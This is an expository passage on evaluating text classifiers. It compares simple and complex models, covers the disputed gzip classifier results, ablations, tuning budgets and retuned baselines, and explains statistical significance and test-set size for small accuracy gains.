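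The regularised BiLSTM had the best score on Reuters and IMDB. On Yelp and AAPD, a score copied from an earlier paper is higher. Adhikari and colleagues could not find the original split of the Yelp data into training and test reviews, so the copied 70.5% was measured on a different test set. On AAPD, the SGM score is the best its creators reported, while the BiLSTM scores are averages over five training runs. Running the creators' code did not reproduce the SGM score.

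The plain BiLSTM was as good as the re-implemented attention network on IMDB, AAPD and Yelp, and 0.3 points worse on Reuters. So even before regularisation, which added between 0.3 and 2.1 points, there was little sign that attention or the sentence level helped. (How far careful training explains gains of this kind is a question for the next section.)

The linear support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that places a flat boundary between two classes, as far as possible from the nearest training texts. On Reuters it beat every model except the regularised BiLSTM and a convolutional network that scored 0.1 points higher. On the two star-rating datasets it was about ten points behind. Removing attention did not lower scores on those datasets, but removing word order altogether lowered them a lot.

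### Word counts against graph networks

Graph networks for text, such as Text GCN, are more complex than a linear classifier, but many of them also ignore word order. Galke and colleagues compared such networks with WideMLP, which takes word counts as input and has one wide hidden layer. They have since extended the comparison to methods published up to May 2026. It includes only results from the standard training and test sets, and only graph networks trained without the test documents. Scores are accuracies in percent.

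| Model | 20 Newsgroups | R8 | R52 | Ohsumed | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on single words | 83.44 | 97.49 | 94.70 | 67.40 | 76.36 |
| WideMLP | 83.31 | 97.27 | 93.89 | 63.95 | 76.72 |
| Text GCN | 80.88 | 94.00 | 89.39 | 56.32 | 74.60 |
| HeteGCN (graph) | 84.59 | 97.17 | 93.89 | 63.79 | 75.62 |
| TextSSL (graph) | 85.26 | 97.81 | 95.48 | 70.59 | 79.74 |
| BERT-base | 87.21 | 98.03 | 96.17 | 71.46 | 86.61 |
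| DeBERTa-base | 87.60 | 98.30 | 97.10 | 75.94 | 89.98 |

Text GCN was less accurate than WideMLP on all five datasets, and less accurate than logistic regression, another linear classifier, on four. Its successor HeteGCN was better than WideMLP only on 20 Newsgroups. More recent graph networks have done better. TextSSL beat both word-count models on every dataset but was less accurate than BERT on all of them. Its lead over the SVM was 0.3 points on R8 and 3.4 on MR.

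Galke and colleagues argue that a graph built from a collection of texts cannot contain information that the texts lack. At most it makes some of that information easier to use. A graph of citations between papers can add information, because the links come from outside the text. One graph network, MHGAT, has the highest score of any method on 20 Newsgroups, 92.68%, but it adds links that record word positions, so it is not a bag-of-words model. 20 Newsgroups is also the only one of these datasets where many documents exceed BERT's limit of 512 tokens, which may have lowered BERT's score.

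Combining a graph network with a pre-trained Transformer has not clearly helped either. ConTextING adds a graph network to RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved pre-training. ConTextING was less accurate than RoBERTa-base alone on four of the five datasets and 0.75 points more accurate on the fifth, MR.

Word-count models have improved too. A recent linear SVM, CFE-IterativeAdditive, gives extra weight to words that match the names of the classes. It correctly classified 97.94% of the 2,189 test articles in R8, two articles fewer than BERT-base.

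### The gzip classifier

*“Low-Resource” Text Classification* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, July 2023) describes a classifier with no trained parameters. It relies on gzip, a common file-compression program that stores a repeated string as a reference to its earlier occurrence. Two texts on the same subject tend to share more strings, so compressing them together saves more space.

In *gzip+kNN*, the paper's first author, writing as bazingagin, gives an example with three headlines. The first is about a tiny flying robot and the second is about a swimming medal, and each compresses to 72 bytes. When joined to the third headline, also about a flying robot, the first compresses to 122 bytes and the second to 130. The first adds fewer bytes because it shares more with the third.

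The method turns this into a distance between two texts. If J is the compressed length of the two joined together, and S and L are the shorter and the longer of their separate compressed lengths, the distance is:

(J − S) / L

The gzip method, written in 14 lines of code, computes a text's distance to every training text and picks the most common label among the nearest ones. Jiang and colleagues reported 93.7% accuracy on AG News, against 94.4% for BERT, but only 63.8% on Yahoo! Answers, against 76.8%. In their tests, the method beat BERT on all five datasets in languages or spellings that BERT's pre-training text did not cover, including news in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili.

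Ken Schutte examined the code and found that the scores were too high. Sinai (2023), who credits Schutte with the discovery and wrote an independent version of the method, explains that the code mishandled ties. The paper used the two nearest neighbours. If their labels differ, the vote is tied, and a real classifier has to choose without knowing the answer. The original code counted the prediction as correct if either label was right.

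Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, recalculated gzip's scores with ties broken at random. When exactly one of the two neighbours had the correct label, the original scoring counted the prediction as right, but a random choice would be right only half the time. On 20 Newsgroups the accuracy fell by 12.2 points, from 68.5% to 56.3%, so about 24% of the test messages had such a tie. The average over seven datasets fell from 82.0% to 73.0%. Using only the nearest neighbour, which rules out ties, gave 75.4%. BERT averaged 88.1% and, with fair scoring, was ahead of gzip on all seven.

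The gzip method also scored 99.8% on DengueFilipino, a set of Filipino texts, but Opitz found that the dataset's training and test texts appeared to be identical. selfhwa reported the problem on the site that hosts the dataset (*Test data split maybe wrong?*), and sabilmakbar corrected the loading script (*Fix the file pointer in Dataset Loading for Test Split*), which cut the test set from 4,015 texts to 500. When a test text is also in the training set, its nearest neighbour is normally its own copy, with the right label. The second neighbour may have another label, but the generous tie rule still counted the answer as correct. With random tie-breaking, the score on the faulty data was 85.1%.

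Whether the tie rule was a mistake is disputed. Raschka, who also re-implemented the method, attributes the inflated numbers to a coding bug. bazingagin replied that the code computed an upper limit on purpose and that an appendix to the paper said so, but agreed that it was unfair to compare an upper limit with other models' ordinary scores. In the revised results with full training data, gzip was best only on Sogou. With five labelled examples per class, it was still best on four of the five unfamiliar datasets. The same post calls the method "overhyped" and points out that the paper tested only topic classification.

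Opitz also replaced gzip with a simpler method, which reduces each text to the set of its words longer than three letters. The distance between two texts is one minus the fraction of their distinct words that they share. With fair scoring, this method beat gzip on five of the seven datasets and by 1.4 points on average. (Opitz reports six in the text, but the paper's table shows gzip slightly ahead on Kinyarwanda and Swahili news.) With 100 examples per class, the word-set method classified the DBpedia test set in about five minutes, while gzip took almost 16 hours.

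A linear classifier trained on TF-IDF word counts did better than both, averaging 87.8%, compared with 88.1% for BERT. The averages are close because each model led on different datasets. The linear classifier was ahead on the three African-language news datasets, where BERT's pre-training text was of little use, and BERT was ahead on all four English datasets. The linear classifier led by 5.1 points on Kinyarwanda, and BERT led by 6.0 points on Ohsumed.

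Compression methods have also improved since. In the comparison by Galke and colleagues, a newer one that uses a single nearest neighbour scores 81.4% on 20 Newsgroups and 96.5% on R8. It is still less accurate than the SVM trained on single words on every dataset where both have scores, and the gap on Ohsumed is 24 points.

### When word order matters

Defenders of complex models reply that simple ones do well mostly on easy topic tasks, and the results on R8 and MR fit this claim. On R8, DeBERTa, a later and stronger relative of BERT, beat the SVM on single words by 0.81 points, or about 18 of the 2,189 test articles. DeBERTa made a third fewer errors there, but the SVM had made few to begin with. On the film-review sentences of MR, DeBERTa led by 13.6 points, or about 480 of the 3,554 sentences.

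Galke and colleagues tested the role of word order by removing BERT's position vectors before fine-tuning. BERT normally adds a vector to each token that depends on its position in the text. Attention by itself does not depend on word order, so without these vectors BERT gives the same output for "the film is good, not bad" and "the film is bad, not good".

| Accuracy (%) | R8 | MR |
|---|---|---|
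| WideMLP (word counts) | 97.27 | 76.72 |
| BERT without positions | 97.39 | 80.35 |
| BERT with positions | 98.03 | 86.61 |

On R8, BERT lost 0.64 points and ended up slightly behind the SVM on single words. On MR it lost 6.3 points, nearly two thirds of its lead over WideMLP. The rest of the lead presumably comes from pre-training, which gives BERT information about words that are rare in the 7,108 training sentences.

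The test probably overstates the value of word order. Google pre-trained BERT with position vectors, so removing them afterwards also disrupts what the network had learned. On 20 Newsgroups the loss was between five and six points, which leaves BERT below WideMLP, a model that never used word order. Galke and colleagues also mention an experiment in which Sinha and colleagues pre-trained BERT on text with no word order and restored the order for fine-tuning. This made little difference, so BERT seems able to learn what it needs to know about order from the labelled examples.

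Reading words in order is also not enough for a large gain. In the same comparison, an LSTM with pre-trained word vectors reached 77.33% accuracy on MR, almost the same as an SVM on runs of up to three words (77.35%). Convolutional networks ranged from 77.75% to 81.5%, depending on the paper. The large gains on MR came with pre-trained Transformers, so for single sentences the extra complexity helped mainly when combined with training on a lot of outside text.

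Results on other sentiment data show the same pattern. On GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled with emotions, the best WideMLP scored 40.1 F1 and DeBERTa scored 56.5. Opitz tested the simple methods on tweet sentiment, where guessing scores 50%. With 1,000 examples per class, gzip scored 55.7% and the trained linear classifier scored 69.2%.

But the split between topics and sentiment does not explain every result. Ohsumed is a topic dataset, yet DeBERTa beat the single-word SVM by 8.5 points there. It has only 3,357 training abstracts for 23 disease classes, about 146 per class, and pre-training tends to help most when labels are scarce. Yelp polarity is a sentiment dataset, yet fastText matched VDCNN there. It has 560,000 training reviews, and they are long. A long review usually contains several words that show the writer's opinion, while the meaning of a single sentence may depend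 on one "not".

The simple model even won on EconBiz, the hardest topic task in the comparison. EconBiz consists of economics papers, with 5,661 possible subject labels and almost a million training examples. WideMLP with TF-IDF had an F1 score of 45.4, against 42.1 for BERT-base and 33.6 for BERT-large.

Joulin and colleagues doubted in 2016 that simple tasks such as sentiment analysis were the right ones for evaluating deep networks. Galke and colleagues expect word order to matter more in tasks such as natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a classifier that only counts words cannot tell them apart.

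## Does a gain come from the new component or from tuning and data?

A paper on a new model usually compares its score with an older model's and credits the difference to the new design. But the two models often differ in other ways. The researchers may have tried more settings for the new one, or trained it on more text or for longer. XLNet, for example, differed from BERT-large in its pre-training task, network and amount of training text, and it processed about 16 times as many sequences during pre-training.

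### Removing one component at a time

An ablation removes or swaps one component, keeps everything else the same, and retrains the model. Yang and colleagues did this with a 12-layer version of XLNet. They trained every variant on the same books and Wikipedia text as BERT-base and reported the median of five runs.

XLNet's network comes from Transformer-XL, a Transformer that stores its vectors for one stretch of text and reuses them when it processes the next. The table gives results on SST-2 and on two reading tests. SQuAD 2.0 has questions about a paragraph, and its F1 score measures how much the predicted answer overlaps with the correct one. RACE has multiple-choice questions from English exams in China.

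| Model | SST-2 (accuracy) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | RACE (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 92.78 | 76.30 | 64.3 |
| Transformer-XL network with BERT's pre-training task | 92.60 | 79.56 | 65.03 |
| XLNet, predicting 1 token in 7 | 92.66 | 81.33 | 66.05 |
| XLNet, predicting 1 token in 6 | 93.35 | 80.98 | 66.66 |
| The same, without memory | 92.78 | 80.15 | 65.55 |
| The same, with BERT's next-sentence task added | 92.89 | 79.83 | 66.76 |

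On SQuAD, XLNet's new network added 3.3 points and its new pre-training task another 1.4 to 1.8, for a total of about five. On SST-2, the new network did slightly worse than BERT. XLNet was 0.12 points behind BERT when it predicted one token in seven and 0.57 ahead when it predicted one in six. Changing this training setting mattered as much on SST-2 as removing any one component. XLNet's components look like a large advance on SQuAD but nearly useless on SST-2. One of them, a memory of earlier text, has little to offer on SST-2's single sentences.

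An ablation measures what a component adds to one model, on one benchmark, with one set of training settings, so it can miss how the component's value depends on other design choices. For example, the image model in *Next-Embedding Prediction Makes Strong Vision Learners* (2025) uses QK-Norm, which rescales the vectors that attention compares. Without QK-Norm, training became unstable when the model also used SwiGLU, a type of layer that multiplies two transformed copies of its input.

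It can also be unclear what an ablation removed. *BERT* reported that accuracy fell without the next-sentence task. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) dropped the task too and found little change: SQuAD F1 rose from 78.7 to 79.1 and SST-2 accuracy fell from 92.9% to 92.5%. *RoBERTa* suggests that the original experiment may have removed the task but kept its input format, in which half of the training examples join pieces of two unrelated documents. If so, the model still had the drawbacks of that format without the benefit of the task.

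Few researchers retune a model after removing a component, even though the model's settings were chosen with that component in place. The drop in accuracy can therefore overstate the component's contribution.

### The best of several tries

To tune a model, researchers train it with different combinations of settings and report the version with the highest accuracy on the validation set. The best score tends to rise with the number of combinations they try, even though the model's design stays the same.

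If the settings are random, the chance that all *k* tries score *v* or less is the chance for a single try, multiplied by itself *k* times. This gives the expected best score:

E[best of *k*] = Σ *v* · (P(V ≤ *v*)ᵏ − P(V < *v*)ᵏ)

*V* is the score of one random try, and the sum runs over all possible scores *v*. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed that papers report this value as a curve, for every *k* up to the number of tries. Researchers can estimate the curve from the scores they already have, without extra training.

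Suppose a simple model scores 85% with half of its settings and 86% with the rest. A complex model is harder to tune, and scores 80% with three quarters of its settings and 88% with the remaining quarter. With two random tries, the chance that both miss the good quarter is 0.75² = 0.5625, so the complex model's expected best score is 0.5625 × 80 + 0.4375 × 88 = 83.5%.

| Tries | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
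|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 85.50 | 85.75 | 85.94 | 85.97 | 86.00 | 86.00 |
| Complex model | 82.00 | 83.50 | 85.47 | 86.10 | 87.55 | 87.97 |

The simple model is ahead when each model gets four tries, but the complex model is ahead when each gets five. Two careful groups that used different numbers of tries could therefore publish opposite conclusions about the same models.

Dodge and colleagues found that which model did better depended on how many settings were tried. They trained a bag-of-words classifier (logistic regression) and a convolutional network on the five-class version of the Stanford sentiment data, with 50 random settings for each. The classifier was ahead up to about 10 tries, and the network was ahead after that. The best classifier scored 39.8% on the validation set and the best network scored 40.5%. One training run took 1.6 seconds for the classifier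 on a CPU and 39 seconds for the network on a GPU, so the classifier would stay ahead for longer if the two models were given equal training time instead of equal numbers of tries.

According to *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), researchers with a small tuning budget may conclude that a smaller model beats a bigger one, while those with a large budget may conclude the reverse. On two-class sentiment, Dodge and colleagues compared three ways of giving a classifier pre-trained word vectors and found that the best one depended on computing time. With under two hours, plain GloVe vectors were best. With between six hours and a day, the best choice was a frozen ELMo, a pre-trained LSTM that gives a word different vectors in different sentences. With ten days, fine-tuning ELMo was better.

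Readers usually cannot correct for differences in tuning, because few papers report how many settings were tried. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 random papers from EMNLP 2018, a major conference on language processing. About three quarters reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of tries. For one well-known model on SQuAD, the expected best score matched the published one only after 55 tries, which took 18 days on a GPU. The original paper did not report how the model was tuned.

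A comparison between models with unequal tuning budgets can still be informative if the model with the smaller budget wins, since more tuning would only help it. If the model with the larger budget wins, the cause could be its design, the budget or both. Giving each model the same number of tries does not guarantee a fair comparison either, because researchers know from experience which settings suit a popular model and can search a narrower range.

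### Retuning the older model

A more direct check is to tune the older model as carefully as the new one. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) did this for recurrent networks that predict the next word of a text, in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*. They compared the LSTM, which dates from 1997, with two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design found by an automated search through thousands of candidates. An automatic tuner adjusted the learning rate, several kinds of dropout (setting random values to zero during training) and a few other settings. The tuner made about 1,500 tries for one LSTM.

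The scores below are perplexities, so lower is better. A perplexity of 60 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words. All the models have between 24 and 28 million parameters.

| Design | Penn Treebank, earlier papers | Penn Treebank, retuned | Wikitext-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
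| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

In the earlier papers the LSTM was the worst of the three models, but after tuning it was the best on both datasets. Tuning improved it by 10.7 points and the highway network by only 3.2, probably because the highway network's creators had already tuned it more thoroughly. Melis and colleagues also retrained their models with new random starts and judged a gap of 1.0 to be a reliable difference, so the LSTM's lead of 1.4 over NAS on Penn Treebank is small but probably real.

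Hyperparameters could matter more than architecture. An LSTM had a perplexity of 76.3 on Wikitext-2 with hyperparameters tuned for Penn Treebank, and 65.9 with hyperparameters tuned for Wikitext-2. That gap is larger than the one between the best and worst architectures. On a third, larger dataset of Wikipedia characters, the LSTM and the highway network tied. In document classification, the regularised BiLSTM of Adhikari and colleagues, an older architecture trained with more care, also matched newer ones.

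As Melis and colleagues did with the LSTM, Liu and colleagues kept an existing design, BERT-large, and changed how they trained it to produce RoBERTa. They used larger batches (more examples per update), dropped the next-sentence task, always used full-length sequences, and hid a different random selection of words each time a text came up. They then added more text and trained for longer. The scores are from development (validation) sets.

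| Model | Pre-training text | SST-2 (accuracy) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Books and Wikipedia | 93.7 | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa | Books and Wikipedia | 95.3 | 87.3 |
| RoBERTa | Ten times as much | 95.6 | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa, 3 times as many steps | Ten times as much | 96.1 | 88.7 |
| RoBERTa, 5 times as many steps | Ten times as much | 96.4 | 89.4 |
| XLNet-large | Books and Wikipedia | 94.4 | 87.8 |
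| XLNet-large | About eight to ten times as much | 95.6 | 88.8 |

The error rate on SST-2 fell from 6.3% to 3.6%, a 43% reduction, without a new model design. More than half of that gain came from using the new training recipe on the same text. The comparison is imperfect because RoBERTa has a larger vocabulary, which adds about 20 million parameters to the large model, and the recipe in the second row processes about three times as many sequences as BERT's did.

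Yang and colleagues trained XLNet-large on the same text as BERT, with the same settings, and compared it with the best of three BERT variants, which they called a fair comparison. XLNet was ahead on all eleven benchmarks, by as much as 7.2 points on RTE, a small natural language inference test. Using the same text ruled out extra data as the explanation, but the settings were poor for BERT. RoBERTa, a BERT model trained on the same text with better settings, was 0.9 points ahead of XLNet on SST-2 and only 0.5 behind on SQuAD.

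Yang and colleagues then retrained XLNet on all their data with RoBERTa's settings, and it moved ahead again, scoring 97.0% against RoBERTa's 96.4% on SST-2 and 90.6 against 89.4 on SQuAD, though it was slightly behind on RTE. The two models were still trained on different text, which may explain part of the remaining gap. XLNet's design probably helps on reading tasks, but its lead on SQuAD shrank from 7.0 points over the original BERT to 1.2 over RoBERTa, a well-trained BERT.

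The same problem arises with recent models. ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, had better published scores than DeBERTaV3, but its creators did not disclose its training data in detail. In *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025) trained a French ModernBERT on the same 275 billion tokens as an existing French DeBERTaV3 and a French RoBERTa. They tuned all the models and averaged five runs.

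| Same French training data | Review sentiment (accuracy) | Question answering (F1) | Sentence inference (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa design | 95.07 | 80.39 | 81.75 |
| ModernBERT design | 95.18 | 81.34 | 83.28 |
| DeBERTaV3 design | 95.63 | 83.04 | 84.82 |

When trained on the same data, DeBERTaV3 scored higher than ModernBERT on every task, even though ModernBERT made about three passes over the data and DeBERTaV3 made one. ModernBERT trained faster, processing a trillion tokens in 1,300 GPU-hours, while DeBERTaV3 took 2,700 GPU-hours to process about a quarter as many, partly because its code lacked newer engineering optimisations. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the network architecture, because DeBERTaV3 also has a different pre-training task, detecting words that another model has replaced.

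Here too, the models differed much less on sentiment classification than on the other tasks. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.56 points on reviews and about three points on sentence inference.

### Do improvements carry over to other code, tasks and sizes?

A component that helps in the experiment that introduced it may not help elsewhere. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested this on more than 40 published changes to the Transformer. They implemented all of them in one codebase, with a baseline of 223 million parameters and nearly the same training settings. They pre-trained each variant and fine-tuned it on language understanding, summarisation and question answering, and also trained each one from scratch on translation.

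Most changes did not help. Most of those that did were small, such as SwiGLU layers or RMS normalisation (a simpler way to keep values in a stable range), made the model larger or slower, or had originally been developed in the same codebase. SwiGLU raised the average score on SuperGLUE, a group of language-understanding tasks, from 71.7 to 76.0. Some larger redesigns scored far below the baseline.

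Fixed settings may favour the baseline, because researchers had already found settings that suit it. Narang and colleagues replied that a truly useful change should not depend much on settings, and tested the objection on one design, the Universal Transformer. They tried 25 configurations, and only two improved on the first result. The best reached a loss of 2.265, worse than the baseline's 2.182. They also asked the inventors of 12 of the changes to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

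Even this study is not precise enough to rank the changes that helped. Replacing the baseline's activation function with GeLU left the final pre-training loss unchanged at 1.838, yet the SuperGLUE score rose by 4.1 points. Each variant had only one full pre-training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Model size matters too. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten designs at several sizes, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. One was the Evolved Transformer, which came from an automated search and mixes convolutions with attention. These are its SuperGLUE scores:

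| Size | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 56.9 | 65.3 | 74.0 | 78.3 | 81.5 |
| Evolved Transformer | 57.1 | 66.2 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 78.3 |

The Evolved Transformer was slightly ahead at the two smallest sizes and behind at the others. Its lead at the small size is weak evidence, since that version had about 30% more parameters than the Transformer and scored lower on two other groups of tasks. Narang and colleagues had found the opposite at base size, with the Evolved Transformer two points ahead on SuperGLUE. The two studies used the same software library and pre-training text but got different results, so a single comparison between two designs can come out either way.

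Other designs had clearer trouble with size. Performer, which approximates attention to save computation on long texts, scored 53.4 at base size and 52.4 at large. The ordinary Transformer improved the most consistently with size, although it was not the most accurate at every size. A paper that tests a component only on small models may therefore give a wrong idea of its value in large ones. (The costs of scaling up belong to a later section.)

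Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer changes and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They trained a baseline model and 19 modified versions, each with 1.2 billion parameters, on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings. (The paper's count of 20 includes the baseline.) They scored each model by its average accuracy on 12 tests and estimated chance variation by training the baseline three times.

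Six changes appeared to help, six appeared to hurt, and seven were too close to the baseline to tell. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only two improvements remained. Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, added 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which changes where the network normalises its values, added 0.7 points. Zhao and colleagues then trained some of the models at 3 billion parameters, where all three attempts with HybridNorm broke down.

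Softpick still helped at the larger size, but it fell from first to sixth among the seven improvements that completed training. The best was now a combination of QK-Norm and GeGLU, a close relative of SwiGLU, which had not been clearly better than the baseline at 1.2 billion. All seven still beat the baseline, so the smaller experiment predicted whether a change helps better than it predicted which change helps most. The 3-billion baseline was run only once, so an unlucky result there would have made all seven look better than they were.

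The study did not tune settings for each change, and some of the changes' inventors had reported gains with much larger models. Zhao and colleagues limit their conclusion to models of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

### Components that lasted

Many results in this section favour older designs, but some components, most clearly attention, have given large and lasting gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared small Transformers with LSTMs as language models. They based the LSTM on the practice of Melis and colleagues and tuned the learning rate for both designs, so a neglected baseline is unlikely to explain the result. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach one target loss and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, whereas the later changes to it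 that they tested gave about the same gain at every size.

When Narang and colleagues replaced the Transformer's self-attention with convolutions, its SuperGLUE score fell from 71.7 to 63.1 with one kind of convolution and 58.3 with another. Many SuperGLUE tasks require relating one passage to another, which Tay and colleagues consider hard for convolutions. Classifying a single text requires less of this, which may be why attention added so little to recurrent networks in the document-classification tests of Adhikari and colleagues.

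Shortcut connections did not help the shallower networks of Conneau and colleagues, but they have also lasted, and every standard Transformer uses them. Zhao and colleagues tested four proposed replacements for or extensions to them. None improved on the ordinary shortcut, and three were clearly worse.

Some smaller changes have become standard as well. SwiGLU and RMS normalisation, two of the few changes that helped in 2021, were part of the baseline in the 2026 study. The models in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) also use RMS normalisation, including on the vectors that attention compares (QK-Norm). But wide use doesn't prove a benefit. The developers of the image model mentioned earlier found that SwiGLU improved it only marginally, and kept it to match the design of other current models.

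Small gains can also add up. If five independent changes each remove 2% of a model's errors, together they remove 9.6%. RoBERTa's last three steps on SST-2 added only 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 points, but together they cut the remaining errors by 23%.

The effects of changes to a network's design often depend on each other. Gundlach and colleagues measured the computation saved by each of a series of improvements, including the move from LSTMs to Transformers. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two on their own. Multiplying the separate savings would predict a 21.7-fold reduction in computation, but a model with all the improvements achieved 7.9-fold.

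In the 2026 study, QK-Norm alone added 0.5 points, and selective attention alone, a method that learns to ignore distracting words, added 0.4 to 0.5. Using both added only 0.2. The baseline's score varied by about 0.2 points from run to run, so it is hard to tell whether the two changes have overlapping effects or whether chance made the separate gains look larger than they were.

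## How large must a difference be before it is more than chance?

A test set is a sample, so if the compilers of AG News had drawn another 7,600 articles from the same sources, every model would score slightly differently. Training also involves chance, because a network starts from random numbers and processes its examples in random order. The difference between two models' scores has to be larger than both kinds of variation before it is evidence about their designs.

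### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model labels each text correctly with probability *p*, independently of the other texts. Count a correct label as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Each result then has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Variances of independent results add up, so the number of correct labels among *n* texts has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Accuracy is that number divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

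SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A model's measured accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of its true accuracy about 95% of the time. If a model scores 95% on AG News, the standard error is 0.25 points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 94.5% to 95.5%. On TREC-6, which has 500 test questions, the standard error for the same score is almost one point.

If two models are tested on separate data, the variances of their scores add, so the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). Dividing the difference by this number gives *z*. A *z* above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, meaning that two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, less than one time in 20.

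The table gives the standard errors for some of the best scores in the earlier comparisons. The last column gives the lead that another model of similar accuracy would need if it were evaluated on a separate test set of the same size.

| Benchmark | Test texts | Model and accuracy | Standard error (points) | Lead needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 7,600 | XLNet, 95.55% | 0.24 | 0.66 |
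| DBpedia | 70,000 | XLNet, 99.40% | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Yelp polarity | 38,000 | XLNet, 98.63% | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Yelp Full | 50,000 | XLNet, 72.95% | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| IMDb | 25,000 | XLNet, 96.80% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| R8 | 2,189 | DeBERTa, 98.30% | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| MR | 3,554 | DeBERTa, 89.98% | 0.50 | 1.40 |

Some small gains pass this test easily. XLNet's 1.31-point lead over BERT-large on IMDb has a *z* of 7.6. On the 650,000 test reviews of Amazon Full, VDCNN gained 0.39 points by going from 17 to 29 layers, a difference with a *z* of 4.6. Random variation in the test sample does not explain either gain.

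### Two models on the same texts

In practice, models take the same test, and the calculation above ignores this. Some articles are hard for every model, and a test set with many of them lowers both scores together. McNemar's test removes this shared part by using only the items on which exactly one of the two models is right. Call these counts *b*, where only the first model is right, and *c*, where only the second is. If the models are equally good, each such item is a coin toss that moves *b* − *c* up or down by one, so *b* − *c* has variance *b* + *c*:

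*z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*)

On AG News, XLNet misclassifies 338 articles (4.45%) and ULMFiT misclassifies 381 (5.01%), a gap of 43. If the models had been tested on separate samples, *z* would be 1.6, which is not significant. For the paired test, *b* + *c* depends on how many errors the two models share. If they share *s* errors, then *b* is 381 − *s*, *c* is 338 − *s*, and *z* is 43/√(719 − 2*s*).

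| Shared errors | Only XLNet right (*b*) | Only ULMFiT right (*c*) | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 364 | 321 | 1.64 |
| 119 | 262 | 219 | 1.96 |
| 224 | 157 | 114 | 2.61 |
| 338 | 43 | 0 | 6.56 |

The first row shows the result if the models' errors were unrelated, which matches the result for separate samples. The lead is significant if the models share at least 119 errors.

Data on other models can be used to estimate how many errors XLNet and ULMFiT share, which their error rates alone do not show. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, obtained the test predictions of ten strong models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and fitted a formula that predicts how often two models agree from their accuracies. For XLNet and ULMFiT, it predicts 224 shared errors, the third row of the table. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises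 of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of large language models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score. That rule gives a *z* of about 2.3. Both estimates suggest that XLNet's lead is more than luck in the choice of test texts, though neither is based on news articles.

On DBpedia, by contrast, the gap between XLNet and BERT-large is probably not significant. Yang and colleagues report error rates of 0.60% for XLNet and 0.64% for BERT-large, a difference of 28 articles out of 70,000. That is significant only if the models disagree on about 204 articles or fewer, which requires them to share at least 332 of XLNet's 420 errors. The formula from GLUE predicts about 550 disagreements, which gives a *z* of 1.2. If BERT-large's error rate is instead the 0.62% that Sun and colleagues reported, the difference is 14 articles, and it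 is significant only if the models disagree on 51 or fewer.

A net lead of fewer than six items is never significant at the 5% level, however much the models overlap. When the models disagree on few items, the exact version of the test calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. Five wins out of five have a two-sided probability of 6.25%, and six out of six have 3.1%. The linear classifier that came within two articles of BERT-base on R8 is therefore statistically tied with it.

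### How many test items a small gain needs

A result that is not significant may only mean that the test set was too small. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Measured differences scatter around the true one, so for 80% of them to be above 1.96 standard errors, the true difference must be about 2.80 standard errors. Without pairing, the number of test items for this is:

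*n* = 2.80² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/(*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Detecting an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81% takes about 25,000 test items, while detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about 300,000. Both improvements remove 5% of the errors, and both test sets contain a similar number of errors, around 5,000 and 6,000. XLNet made 338 errors on AG News and 420 on DBpedia, so a 5% reduction on either would almost certainly go undetected.

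Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, estimate that the first of these improvements takes a few thousand items to detect and the second a hundred times as many. Pairing lowers the number of items needed, but the GLUE formula still gives about 10,000 for the first and about 125,000 for the second. A few thousand would be enough only if the two models agreed on about 95% of the items. The factor of a hundred also looks too high. A gap ten times smaller would need a hundred times the data if the models disagreed equally often, but models with 98% accuracy disagree about an eighth as often as models with 80%.

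Bowman and Dahl's practical conclusion, that benchmarks must become much harder or much larger, does not depend on these details. They calculate that having ten people label each of 500,000 examples would cost over a million dollars at $15 an hour. Amazon Full avoided that cost by using star ratings as labels.

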